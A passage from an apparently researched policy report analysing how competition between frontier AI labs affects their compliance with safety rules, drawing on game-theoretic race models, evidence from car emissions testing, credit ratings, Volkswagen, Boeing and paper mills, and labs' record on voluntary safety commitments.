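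In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Each team cuts its safety until the extra chance of winning is no longer worth the extra risk. With n teams, that happens at a safety level of μ / (e × n), or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solved two harder cases, in which teams know their own skill or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

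| | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams instead of two | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Skill matters half as much (μ = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Half the enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Adding teams to the race usually makes disaster more likely, because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. The exception is when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal, because the winner of a crowded race is then likely to be a very able team that doesn't need to take risks. Disaster is also more likely when skill matters less, because skimping on safety then gives a team a bigger advantage.

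Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams can take more risks when they know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will take risks to catch up, and a leader that can see a rival close behind will cut safety precautions to stay ahead. Frontier developers can learn a good deal about one another from public releases, so the right-hand column is probably closest to their position.

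The model is very simple, since teams choose once, cannot respond to each other, and break no law by being careless. It still shows why a lab might sincerely want a rule that it would be tempted to break. When nobody knows anyone's skill, requiring full safety from every team would remove the risk of disaster without changing any team's chance of winning. But unless skill mattered enough to make them all cautious anyway, each team would gain by cutting its own safety a little while the others obeyed.

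### Racing over time

Real labs can watch their rivals and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can do the same. Each chooses how fast to develop at every moment, while safety research advances at a steady pace. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

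The firms' behavior depends on how large that risk is. If it is low, each firm does better by racing, and no promise of restraint can last. If it is high, endless racing is not stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. In between, either racing or restraint can be stable, and a firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing too, though both firms would earn more if both held back.

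Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm that can build a model privately and reveal it later can gain a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues had found that knowledge of rivals was dangerous, but the teams they modelled could not use it to respond to a rival's move. Fudenberg and Koh's result seems more relevant to labs that release one model after another, and it supports rules that make labs disclose what they have built internally.

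*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three labs, from the point at which AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to the point at which it surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under a common rule on how much computing power each lab devotes to making its models more capable, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6 per cent. If the labs race, the chance is 53 per cent with two labs and 81 per cent with four. The inputs come from an illustrative scenario, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

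Gan finds that labs can comply with a safety rule and still offset part of its benefit by developing faster. Suppose a rule makes every lab raise the share of its computing power that it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent. Because the extra safety work makes speed less dangerous, the labs also raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54 per cent. Gan expects the same weakness in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The Accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but it sets no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop.

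### Would a lab comply if its rivals did?

Whether a racing lab can be a conditional complier depends on what it would gain by cheating while everyone else complied. Suppose two labs each decide whether to run the three-week test or cheat by skipping it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by cheating whatever its rival does, while in an assurance game it does better by cheating only if its rival cheats too.

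| Payoff to the lab | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: lab complies | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: lab cheats | 5 | 1 |
| Assurance game: lab complies | 3 | 0 |
| Assurance game: lab cheats | 2 | 1 |

An experimental game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has the first structure in every round. Unsafe development moves a company forward by 1.5 steps and safe development by 1, and the unsafe choice earns more in that round whatever the rival does. At the end of the game, however, a company that has often been unsafe is more likely to lose everything it has earned. A lab in that position would not comply merely because it trusted its rivals. In the table, a lab that is certain its rival will comply still gets 5 from cheating and 3 from complying, so only an expected penalty of more than 2 would make complying the better choice.

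Trust matters much more in the assurance game. If the lab thinks its rival will comply with probability q, complying is worth 3q and cheating is worth 2q + (1 − q). The two are equal when q is a half, so the lab complies if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. This condition is easy to meet with one rival but harder with several. Suppose the lab has four rivals, and any one of them could spoil its position by cheating. If it thinks each has an 80 per cent chance of complying, it has only a 41 per cent chance that all four will.

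Enforcement encourages this lab to comply in two ways. An expected penalty of 0.5 would halve the confidence it needs that its rivals will comply, from 50 to 25 per cent, and the same penalty makes those rivals more likely to comply. Training would do neither if the lab already knew how to run the test. Training could still help if it made the test quicker, because the lab would lose less ground in the race if the test took four days instead of three weeks. But training one lab does little to assure it that the others will comply.

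Scholz found a similar pattern among taxpayers, who were more likely to pay honestly when they trusted the government and believed that other citizens were honest too. In his account, the tax agency supports such people by credibly assuring them that others are paying, which is different from deterring each of them. Labs may be harder to reassure than taxpayers because a single cheat matters much more in such a small industry.

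The assurance depends on the regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that repeated dealings with the same few firms help cooperation develop but also help those firms capture the agency. In their version of Scholz's game, a captured regulator starts to count the firm's gains as its own, and may eventually prefer being cheated to fighting the firm. A conditional complier that suspected a rival had captured the regulator would have little reason to keep complying.

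Nobody has shown whether frontier developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, and the answer may differ from rule to rule. Gan's model resembles a prisoner's dilemma, because each lab would gain by speeding up again after a voluntary pledge. Fudenberg and Koh's middle range is closer to an assurance game. Undemanding duties, such as publishing a safety framework, are more likely to create an assurance game, while duties that delay a release are more likely to create a prisoner's dilemma.

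### Could the market reward compliance?

These models may exaggerate the pressure to cheat. Gan's model, for example, leaves out what labs earn from customers during the race, and customers may prefer a careful supplier. In the worked example, the lab with an effective weight of 0.72 was only 0.86 units short of complying, and several groups besides the regulator could supply that amount.

The incentive that customers create has the best-developed theory. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that build products on an AI company's model and bear costs when it is unsafe. These businesses will pay more for a safer model, which gives the AI company a reason to invest in safety. Competition between them generally increases that investment. In the worked example, customers would have to pay a compliant lab about 0.24 more per release, or 8 per cent of its normal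 payoff of 3. If they did not learn of a breach until the next release, the figure would be about 0.33. But customers pay for protection against their own losses. A bank would pay for a model that does not leak its data, but it has much less reason to pay for testing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Insurers could make a breach expensive by raising a lab's premiums or refusing cover. To deter a breach, the expected loss would have to reach 0.86, so if the lab saw a one-in-four chance that its insurer would find out, losing cover would have to mean a loss of about 3.4. Insurance and liability can deter a firm even when a general fear of disaster does not, because the loss falls on that firm alone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that when a catastrophe would hit every competitor and the winner takes nearly everything, the size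 of the catastrophe deters no one, since it lowers every firm's payoff alike. Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful that shared risk can deter racing, but they too find that firms race when the risk is low.

Staff might leave a lab that skipped a test. For this threat to deter the lab, it would have to lose about a third of a unit in every later round, or 0.86 units all at once, when they left. The threat would be stronger if they took their skills to a rival.

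Investors affect the lab's patience. If they accepted slower returns, the lab might weigh the next release at 0.94 instead of 0.9, which would be just enough. They could equally make the lab less patient by withdrawing money if it seemed to be losing. Scholz cites his own research with Syng Rhee, which found that firms falling behind their peers were the most likely to break the law.

A leader may be able to act cautiously because it has less to gain from three more weeks. For that to hold, its lead would have to reduce T from 9 to about 8.1. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams know everyone's skill, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, so a leader with a narrow lead exercises little caution. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a cautious leader lets the follower catch up, and the follower races until it does. A careful leader may therefore do little to restrain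 the labs behind it.

Together, customers paying 0.12 more per release and an expected insurance loss of 0.43 would be enough. But these amounts are small only because the example starts so close to the threshold. If the race had an even chance of ending in each round, customers alone would have to pay 2.4 more per release, which is 80 per cent of the lab's normal payoff. Rewards that arrive over many rounds matter less when a lab thinks the race is nearly over.

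Labs have also asked for common rules. Thomas (2026) writes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published proposals for federal regulation in June 2026. Google wanted a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the leaders of several rival companies supported him. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics suspect government intervention would mainly protect the firms already ahead.

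Even if the requests are sincere, they are consistent with both games. A lab in an assurance game would ask for a common rule and then obey it. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma would also ask, because it gets 3 if every lab complies and only 1 if every lab cheats, but it could then get 5 by cheating while its rivals obeyed. A lab gives up very little by asking for a rule, and asking does not reduce what it could gain by breaking the rule. To restore cooperation in the worked example, the new body would still have to impose an expected penalty of 0.86 for a breach.

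Thomas expects companies to support enforcement against one another, because each rule burdens companies unequally and some firm will always gain when a rival has to follow it. But he describes enforcement as the least developed part of the proposals so far. The proposals generally call for models to meet set standards before release, but do not specify who would check or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

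## How firms in other industries respond to regulators under competition

Game theory suggests that a firm will be more tempted to break a rule when a rival can take its customers. Researchers have looked for this effect in industries where regulators keep detailed records, and have mostly found it. But many firms comply even when inspectors seldom visit and fines are small, which is hard to explain by penalties and profits alone.

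### Car testing in New York and Chile

New York State licenses private garages to test cars for emissions. Between 2007 and 2010 it fixed the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so repair work from loyal customers was worth far more to a garage than the test. A driver whose car failed was 11 per cent less likely to come back the next year. Since garages could not lower the price of a test, they could instead attract drivers by passing cars that should have failed.

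Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, used 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations to compare pass rates for similar cars at stations with different numbers of rivals nearby. Each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by slightly less than 0.1 percentage points. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so each extra rival meant that roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead.

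Pass rates might be higher in busy areas for reasons other than cheating, so Bennett and colleagues also looked at stations that had no customers to lose because they tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as city police cars. Pass rates at these stations did not rise when there were more garages nearby. The effect of competition also depended on the car's age. A mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the car's computer, but this also resets indicators that show whether the computer has had time to check the engine. The rules allowed two unset indicators on cars from 2000 or earlier and only one on newer cars, which made cheating easier on the older cars. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about a quarter of a percentage point and had almost no effect on the newer ones, so competition seems to have led to cheating mainly where the test made it easy.

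New garages responded to nearby rivals at least three times as strongly as established ones. About three-quarters of the new garages closed within two years, which fits Scholz's point that firms near failure care little about the future. This happened under fairly active enforcement. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

Bennett and colleagues inferred the cheating from pass rates rather than observing it, and the effect they found is small enough that a regulator might reasonably ignore it. Research in Chile suggests why. Chile's government decides how many companies may test cars in each local market, and between 2013 and 2024 it brought new competitors into 13 markets, mainly because the number of cars had grown. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) uses more than 15 million inspections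 of older cars to compare the same cars and companies before and after a rival arrived. The overall pass rate at existing companies rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Their pass rate on the emissions test alone rose from 90 to about 95 per cent, so they rejected half as many polluting cars. Air pollution in these markets rose by about 20 per cent.

The increase was largest where a monopoly ended, and further competitors added only a little. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many testing companies, they found almost no effect. Most New York garages already had competition, so the New York figure probably measures the effect of one more rival in a market where cheating is already common.

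The Chilean result also bears on whether firms will obey a rule when each would do so if its rivals did. In Barahona and colleagues' model of two competing companies, either both report honestly or both cheat, much as in an assurance game. The companies share the same pool of drivers in both cases, and cheating puts their right to operate at risk, so they had good reason to settle on honesty. But this common interest was not enough to keep them honest. Pass rates began to rise at least six months before the new rival opened, apparently because the existing companies wanted a reputation for easy passes.

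A stricter limit may not help much if the same people still do the testing. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder studied a state that tightened its car emissions limits. More than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the change took effect, which seems too soon for repairs to be the reason.

### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to default, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business. Then a third agency, Fitch, went from issuing fewer than one in ten ratings in the typical industry in 1997 to about one in three by 2007.

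*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries where Fitch grew at different rates to estimate how competition affected the ratings issued by its two larger rivals from 1995 to 2006. Where Fitch's share was one standard deviation (14 percentage points) higher, those ratings were higher by the equivalent of one step for about one firm in five. With tighter controls, the estimate fell to about one firm in nine.

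The ratings also became less useful for predicting default. Where Fitch's share was low, firms that Standard & Poor's rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe investments, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch's share was high. Becker and Milbourn suggest that an agency protects its reputation for accuracy because it expects future profits from it, and that a new competitor reduces those profits. A racing lab that puts less weight on the next round is in a similar position.

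Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were changing for some other reason. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out in several ways. For instance, they found that company accounts predicted default no worse in the industries where Fitch had gained most, so default was probably no harder to foresee there. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015), which also used Fitch's market share, found no link with ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. The evidence from car testing is stronger, because Barahona and colleagues could follow the same company before and after a rival arrived. Generous ratings also broke no law, so they are better evidence of how competition affects the quality of a judgement than of how it affects compliance.

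### Volkswagen's engine and the German carmakers' tanks

In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to crimes over the sale of about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes how the scheme began. In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers started work on a diesel engine for the American market, which had new limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases. They found they could not design one that would both meet the limits and sell well enough. So they wrote software, known as a defeat device, that recognised the standard laboratory test and turned up the emission controls during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

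One of the engineers, who pleaded guilty separately, admitted that the team could not design an engine that met the standard, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. That account leaves out customer demand and makes Volkswagen look simply unable to comply. The fuller account shows that Volkswagen could have complied by selling fewer cars or none, just as a lab can comply by holding back a model.

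Regulators had trouble recognising the fraud. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published road tests showing far higher emissions than laboratory tests had recorded. American officials asked Volkswagen for an explanation, and for more than 18 months its staff used data and presentations to blame innocent technical faults. In effect, Volkswagen presented itself as willing but unable to comply. The officials asked increasingly detailed questions and tested the cars themselves. If they had only offered technical advice, the fraud would presumably have lasted longer.

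Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that found more emissions cheating where competition was fierce. The Volkswagen case alone cannot show that competition led to the cheating, but the study used road tests of many carmakers' vehicles. It measured competition by each company's market share and by how many similar models a buyer could choose instead.

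Competitors can also break a rule together. BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen knew how to meet Europe's diesel emissions limit and what it would cost, but they agreed to limit how well their cars cleaned their exhaust. The European Commission ruled in 2021 that this agreement broke competition law. The cleaning system uses a fluid stored in a tank that takes up boot space. Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Colluding against Environmental Regulation*, estimate that the average tank held 16 litres and was 13 litres too small to meet the limit. At about €42 per extra litre, a big enough tank would have added about €550 to the manufacturer's cost per car. Buyers would also have paid €231 to avoid losing the boot space.

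Each carmaker could have fitted a small tank without consulting the others. Alé-Chilet and colleagues argue that acting together reduced the expected penalty by between €69 million and €345 million. When regulators catch several companies at once, each suffers less damage to its reputation. A rival that is also breaking the rule has no reason to report it, and a small tank does not look suspicious when rivals' tanks are small too. National authorities may also have hesitated to punish an industry that employed 11 per cent of Germany's manufacturing workers. The estimates depend on what the companies would have done without the agreement, which nobody can observe. In one scenario the whole industry would have complied, and in another it would still have broken the rule, but by less.

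### Boeing's 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The model had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor was faulty, and the pilots tried and failed to keep the nose up.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and very weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the plane. The staff investigated for 18 months, read records from an estimated 600,000 pages and interviewed about two dozen people.

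The House Transportation Committee saw competition as one of the causes. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reprints its finding that Boeing was under "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. Senior managers put countdown clocks in conference rooms, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. Boeing had only one main rival, so competitive pressure can be intense even in a market with few firms.

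Under a programme that Congress had required, the FAA also delegated some certification tasks to manufacturers, so Boeing employees helped decide whether Boeing's plane met the rules. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reports the committee's finding that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own experts at Boeing's request.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had followed the regulations. If so, Boeing fully complied with inadequate rules, and more help with compliance would not have prevented the crashes. The 737 MAX is also a single case, with no similar manufacturer under less pressure for comparison. Some Republicans on the House committee objected that its report was partisan, according to American Machinist's *House Panel Blames Boeing for 737 MAX Failures*. But the pressure was probably not unique to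 Boeing, since whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee of undue pressure on engineers at several manufacturers, and of understaffed FAA offices.

### Firms that comply when fines are small

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, American environmental inspectors seldom visited firms and seldom punished the violations they found, and the expected fine was low compared with the cost of compliance. Firms generally complied anyway. The economist Winston Harrington described this pattern in 1988, and economists now call it the Harrington paradox.

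If the paradox is real, it supports the case that AI labs are willing to comply, because something other than fear of fines must be making firms comply. Managers may care about doing right or about how they look. But Harrington's own explanation did not require good intentions. Agencies inspect firms with bad records more often, so a firm on the watch list may comply to get off it, even if the fine alone would not make compliance worthwhile. Other economists have pointed out that agencies may be lenient with firms that report their own violations.

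The paradox may also be partly an illusion. Nyborg and Telle (2006), in *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, examined Norwegian inspections. In 2001 inspectors found no serious violations but found minor ones at about 80 per cent of firms. Norway punished minor violations lightly and serious ones severely, so firms were avoiding the violations that carried heavy penalties, as the deterrence model predicts. A single compliance rate for both kinds of violation would have hidden this.

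Some of the best evidence on the effect of fines comes from American paper mills. *Stimulating Regulatory Compliance and Ethical Behavior of Organizations*, by Ishwardat, van Steenbergen and colleagues, reviews two studies of these mills by Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward. The first, from 2005, found that when a regulator fined one mill, violations fell by about two-thirds at other mills, roughly as much as at the fined mill. Giving mills information had no such effect. The second, from 2008, found that after a regulator imposed a penalty, pollution fell by 7 per cent across the state, and some mills cut their pollution further than the law required.

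If violations at other mills fell by two-thirds after a regulator fined a neighbouring mill, those mills could probably have prevented most of the violations, because the fine gave them no new knowledge of how to treat waste water. Some may have had to buy equipment or hire staff first, but in that case they had been unable to comply only because they had chosen not to make those investments earlier. The main doubt is whether the fine caused the drop, because a regulator that fines one mill may be inspecting all of them more strictly at the same time.

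The effect also has limits. In a study by Wayne Gray and Ronald Shadbegian, cited by Ishwardat and colleagues, a penalty influenced other plants only within the same state, presumably because managers were judging how strict their own regulator was. In two interview studies, managers denied that penalties on other firms had made them comply more, but they found it reassuring that competitors who broke the rules were penalized. These answers are what we would expect from managers who comply on the condition that their competitors do too.

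### Whether help works

Ishwardat and colleagues collected 35 studies published since 2000 on what makes organisations obey rules or behave ethically. Of these, 27 tested something a regulator had done.

| What the regulator did | Studies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected | 9 | 6 found more compliance or ethical behaviour |
| Imposed sanctions | 12 | 6 found an improvement, 3 had mixed results, and 3 found no effect or a negative one |
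| Named offenders publicly | 2 | Both found an improvement |
| Cooperated or gave support | 2 | Both found an improvement |
| Compared cooperation with deterrence | 8 | 4 found similar effects, 3 favoured deterrence, and 1 favoured cooperation |

These counts can't show whether help or punishment works better. They give a small effect the same weight as a large one, and Ishwardat and colleagues did not search the literature systematically. Only three of the 35 studies were experiments. In the others, enforcement can look useless or even harmful because regulators tend to inspect and punish the worst firms most. Nearly all the studies covered Western countries, and most of those covered only the United States.

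The individual studies show more about when help works. Sarah Stafford found that technical assistance improved compliance at small and medium-sized organisations about as much as inspections did, while sanctions improved it only at medium-sized ones. Her earlier study of hazardous waste found fewer minor violations in American states where regulators relied on education and guidance, but no fewer major ones. The help that worked usually involved close contact. In one study, health regulators and HIV clinics decided together how the rules applied and wrote reports jointly, and the clinics complied more. Sending out information, as with the paper mills, achieved little.

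Ishwardat and colleagues also examined what compliant organisations have in common. Their results suggest that, among the things that make an organisation able to comply, knowledge matters much more than size or money. Five of six studies linked knowledge to better compliance. Only three of eleven found that organisations with more resources complied better, and five found that they complied worse. Two found that large organisations responded less than smaller ones to both help and punishment. A regulator could therefore expect some benefit from explaining a rule to a lab that had misunderstood it, but little from giving more resources to a company that already has plenty.

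### When firms pay their own auditors

Many regulators rely on private auditors, and the firm being audited often chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to commission yearly pollution audits. Under the ordinary system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit even when the true level was above the limit.

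For a randomly selected group of plants, the experiment assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants they audited then reduced their pollution. Because the plants were selected at random, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than most of the research on help and sanctions. It cannot show which change mattered most, because the experiment introduced all the changes at once.

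The auditors in Gujarat, the garages in New York and the rating agencies all depended on customers who wanted a favourable result. More competition between auditors may make this worse, since a customer who dislikes one auditor's result can go to another. Barahona and colleagues therefore propose giving each local market to a single vehicle-testing company, as Ireland, Portugal and Spain do, and making companies compete for the contract instead of for drivers. Where a market has several companies, the state could assign each driver to one of them and tax switching.

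The same problem could arise with the outside testers that the EU code requires labs to use. A testing company that hopes for another contract has a reason to describe a worrying result as inconclusive. Assigning testers at random would be difficult, because few organisations can test a frontier model and some may be expert in only one kind of risk. It would be easier to pay testers from a common fund, or to have a second team repeat a sample of their tests. Both would require labs to give more outsiders access to their models.

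### Unable, unwilling or choosing not to be able

The cases can be sorted by what kept the firm from complying, although two of them do not fit neatly.

| Case | What was missing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small organisations in Stafford's study | Ability | Technical assistance improved compliance and sanctions did not |
| Garages in New York and Chile | Will | They could run the test but passed more cars when they had rivals |
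| German carmakers' fluid tanks | Will | A large enough tank would have cost about €550 more per car |
| Auditors in Gujarat | Will | Their reports became more truthful when someone else chose, paid and checked them |
| American paper mills | Will, or ability they had chosen not to acquire | Violations fell after a fine on a different mill |
| Volkswagen's American diesel cars | Ability it chose not to acquire, then will | It could not meet the limit with an engine that would sell, and it sold the cars anyway |
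| Boeing's 737 MAX | Partly ability, partly will | Engineers misjudged how pilots would react, while managers pressed them to meet the schedule |
| Credit rating agencies | Unclear | They broke no rule, and researchers dispute the effect of competition |

Only the small organisations fit the willing-but-unable description well, and they are the least like AI labs. But the table is not a fair sample of violations. Researchers who study competition choose settings where firms have something to gain from cheating, and prosecutors seldom bring billion-dollar cases over honest mistakes. An ordinary failure, such as an employee forgetting a form, would not appear in either the studies or the prosecutions. The table is therefore better evidence of how competing firms behave when a rule is expensive to follow than of how often firms in general are unable to comply.

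Volkswagen's case is probably the closest to a racing lab's. Its engineers had a real technical problem, and the company committed a crime rather than give up the launch. In 2006, a regulator might have found a team that sincerely wanted to build a clean engine and did not know how. By 2009, the company was selling cars with the defeat device. A lab faces a similar choice when its launch date arrives and its testers still have no reliable result.

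### How far the evidence applies to AI labs

There are far fewer frontier developers than garages in New York. If Chile is a good guide, reducing the number of competing labs from six to three would do little for compliance, because most of the harm there came with the first rival. Having so few labs should make punishment more noticeable, though, since every lab would hear of a fine on any other, whereas a paper mill might never hear of a fine in another state.

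Firms can also break a rule together more easily when there are few of them, as the German carmakers did. Labs would not need a secret agreement. If each could see that the others were running a shorter test than the rules intended, the short test could become normal, and a regulator might hesitate to punish the whole industry. New York can identify a garage that passes far more cars than others because it has thousands to compare, but a regulator overseeing five or six labs would have few to compare.

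Labs are also much richer than most firms in these studies, which weakens the case for paying for their compliance and may make fines less effective. Shimshack and Ward's result came from mills for which a penalty was apparently large or embarrassing enough to matter. A fine that did not matter to one lab would be unlikely to influence the others.

The standards for AI are vaguer than those for car exhaust. This strengthens the case for guidance, but it also gives developers more room to interpret the standards in their own favor. In New York, competition had the most effect where the test left the most room for manipulation. Officials who suspected Volkswagen could measure the exhaust of a moving car, but nobody has an equally direct way to measure whether a model would help someone build a weapon. A lab might therefore be able to keep making technical excuses for much longer than the 18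 months Volkswagen did.

The most important difference is that some harm from AI could not be undone. Most of the evidence on fines and help comes from firms that broke rules many times and did limited damage each time, while regulators caught some of them and the rest adjusted. Regulators caught Volkswagen after about six years of sales, and its cars could still be repaired. The 737 MAX stayed in service after the first crash, and 157 people died in the second. A fine that cuts violations by two-thirds the following year works well at a paper mill, but would be too late if the first violation had already helped someone release a dangerous virus. For duties meant to prevent such harm, a regulator would need to learn whether the lab had run a valid test before the model came out, from someone whose next contract did not depend on the lab.

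## What AI labs have done when safety duties became costly

Frontier developers made safety promises well before any law required them to, so much of their record concerns commitments to governments and policies they wrote for themselves. A lab that broke one of these usually risked only criticism. The record is therefore fairly good evidence of what labs do when nobody can fine them, but weaker evidence of how they would respond to a law with penalties.

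There are four likely explanations when a lab misses or drops a duty: it was unable to meet the duty, it chose to spend the time and money on something else, it thought the rule was wrong, or it feared that its rivals would get ahead. The last two are easy to confuse, because a lab can sincerely believe that a precaution is pointless unless everyone takes it.

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included having people inside and outside the company try to make its models misbehave, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and reporting publicly on safety. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024.

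Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met each one by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple scored lowest with 13.

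A zero on an indicator means only that the researchers found too little public evidence. Except for the promise of public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish what they did, so a company could score zero on something it did well in private. This could plausibly explain the worst result, on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero, since a company might not want to reveal its security measures to thieves. But undisclosed work is unlikely to explain why eight companies scored zero on rewards for outsiders who report flaws, because such a scheme works only if people know about it.

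Inability does little to explain these low scores. Any of these companies could have paid for a reward scheme. Apple is one of the richest companies in the world, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off, so it had less time to comply. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which helps to sell them, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing private information with the government. This difference looks more like a choice about where to spend effort than an inability to comply. Vague wording in the commitments probably explains some of the low scores too, and a few companies had promised to guard model weights although they hardly developed models.

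The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. The forum publishes guidance on carrying out commitments of this kind, so capacity-building might have helped a little. But its members also faced the most public scrutiny, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signatories already worked in ways that suited the commitments.

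### Late frameworks and missing reports

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs shortly before the Paris summit, which suggests that a public deadline was enough to get them to publish.

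xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft in time for Paris and promised a final version within three months. It took about six. A company that had already written a draft knew how to write a framework, so xAI had probably just given the work a low priority.

Labs have also published model reports, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests, late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its report about three weeks later. Google said it had already tested the model for safety and that the first release was only experimental. If it had finished its tests, it could have published the results on the day of release. OpenAI published no separate report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying the model was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a report in August. Google and OpenAI were disputing when the duty to publish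 applied, which is a form of disagreement with the rule. In both cases, the company's interpretation let it release sooner or do less work.

Anthropic's record includes a better example of inability. In October 2024 the company reviewed its first year under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic (2026) still lists the lapses on its website. It finished one round of tests three days late because its staff were improving their methods. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as asking for several answers and keeping the best. In one area, Anthropic could not establish the safety margin the policy called for, because it had no technique for predicting the margin with confidence.

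It looks like more time and staff could quickly have fixed every lapse except the missing margin. The basic techniques were well known, so Anthropic left them out through oversight or haste. Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting lapses that nobody outside would have noticed, which a purely calculating firm would have kept quiet. But it also responded by relaxing the policy, lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six and replacing the numerical margin with a more general requirement. Both changes may have been sensible, but they also show that a company that writes its own rules can end a breach by changing the rule.

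### Promises that labs rewrote

Two labs have changed their frameworks so that their precautions depend on what their rivals do. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

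OpenAI presented the clause as a response to changes at the frontier, so rivalry almost certainly explains it. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests for whether a model could spread disinformation. That decision looks more like a disagreement about which risks belong in a framework than a response to rivals. According to The Decoder, the new version of the framework came soon after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI said automated tests had made the reviews more efficient. That could be true, but outsiders would need the test results to tell whether the reviews were efficient or rushed.

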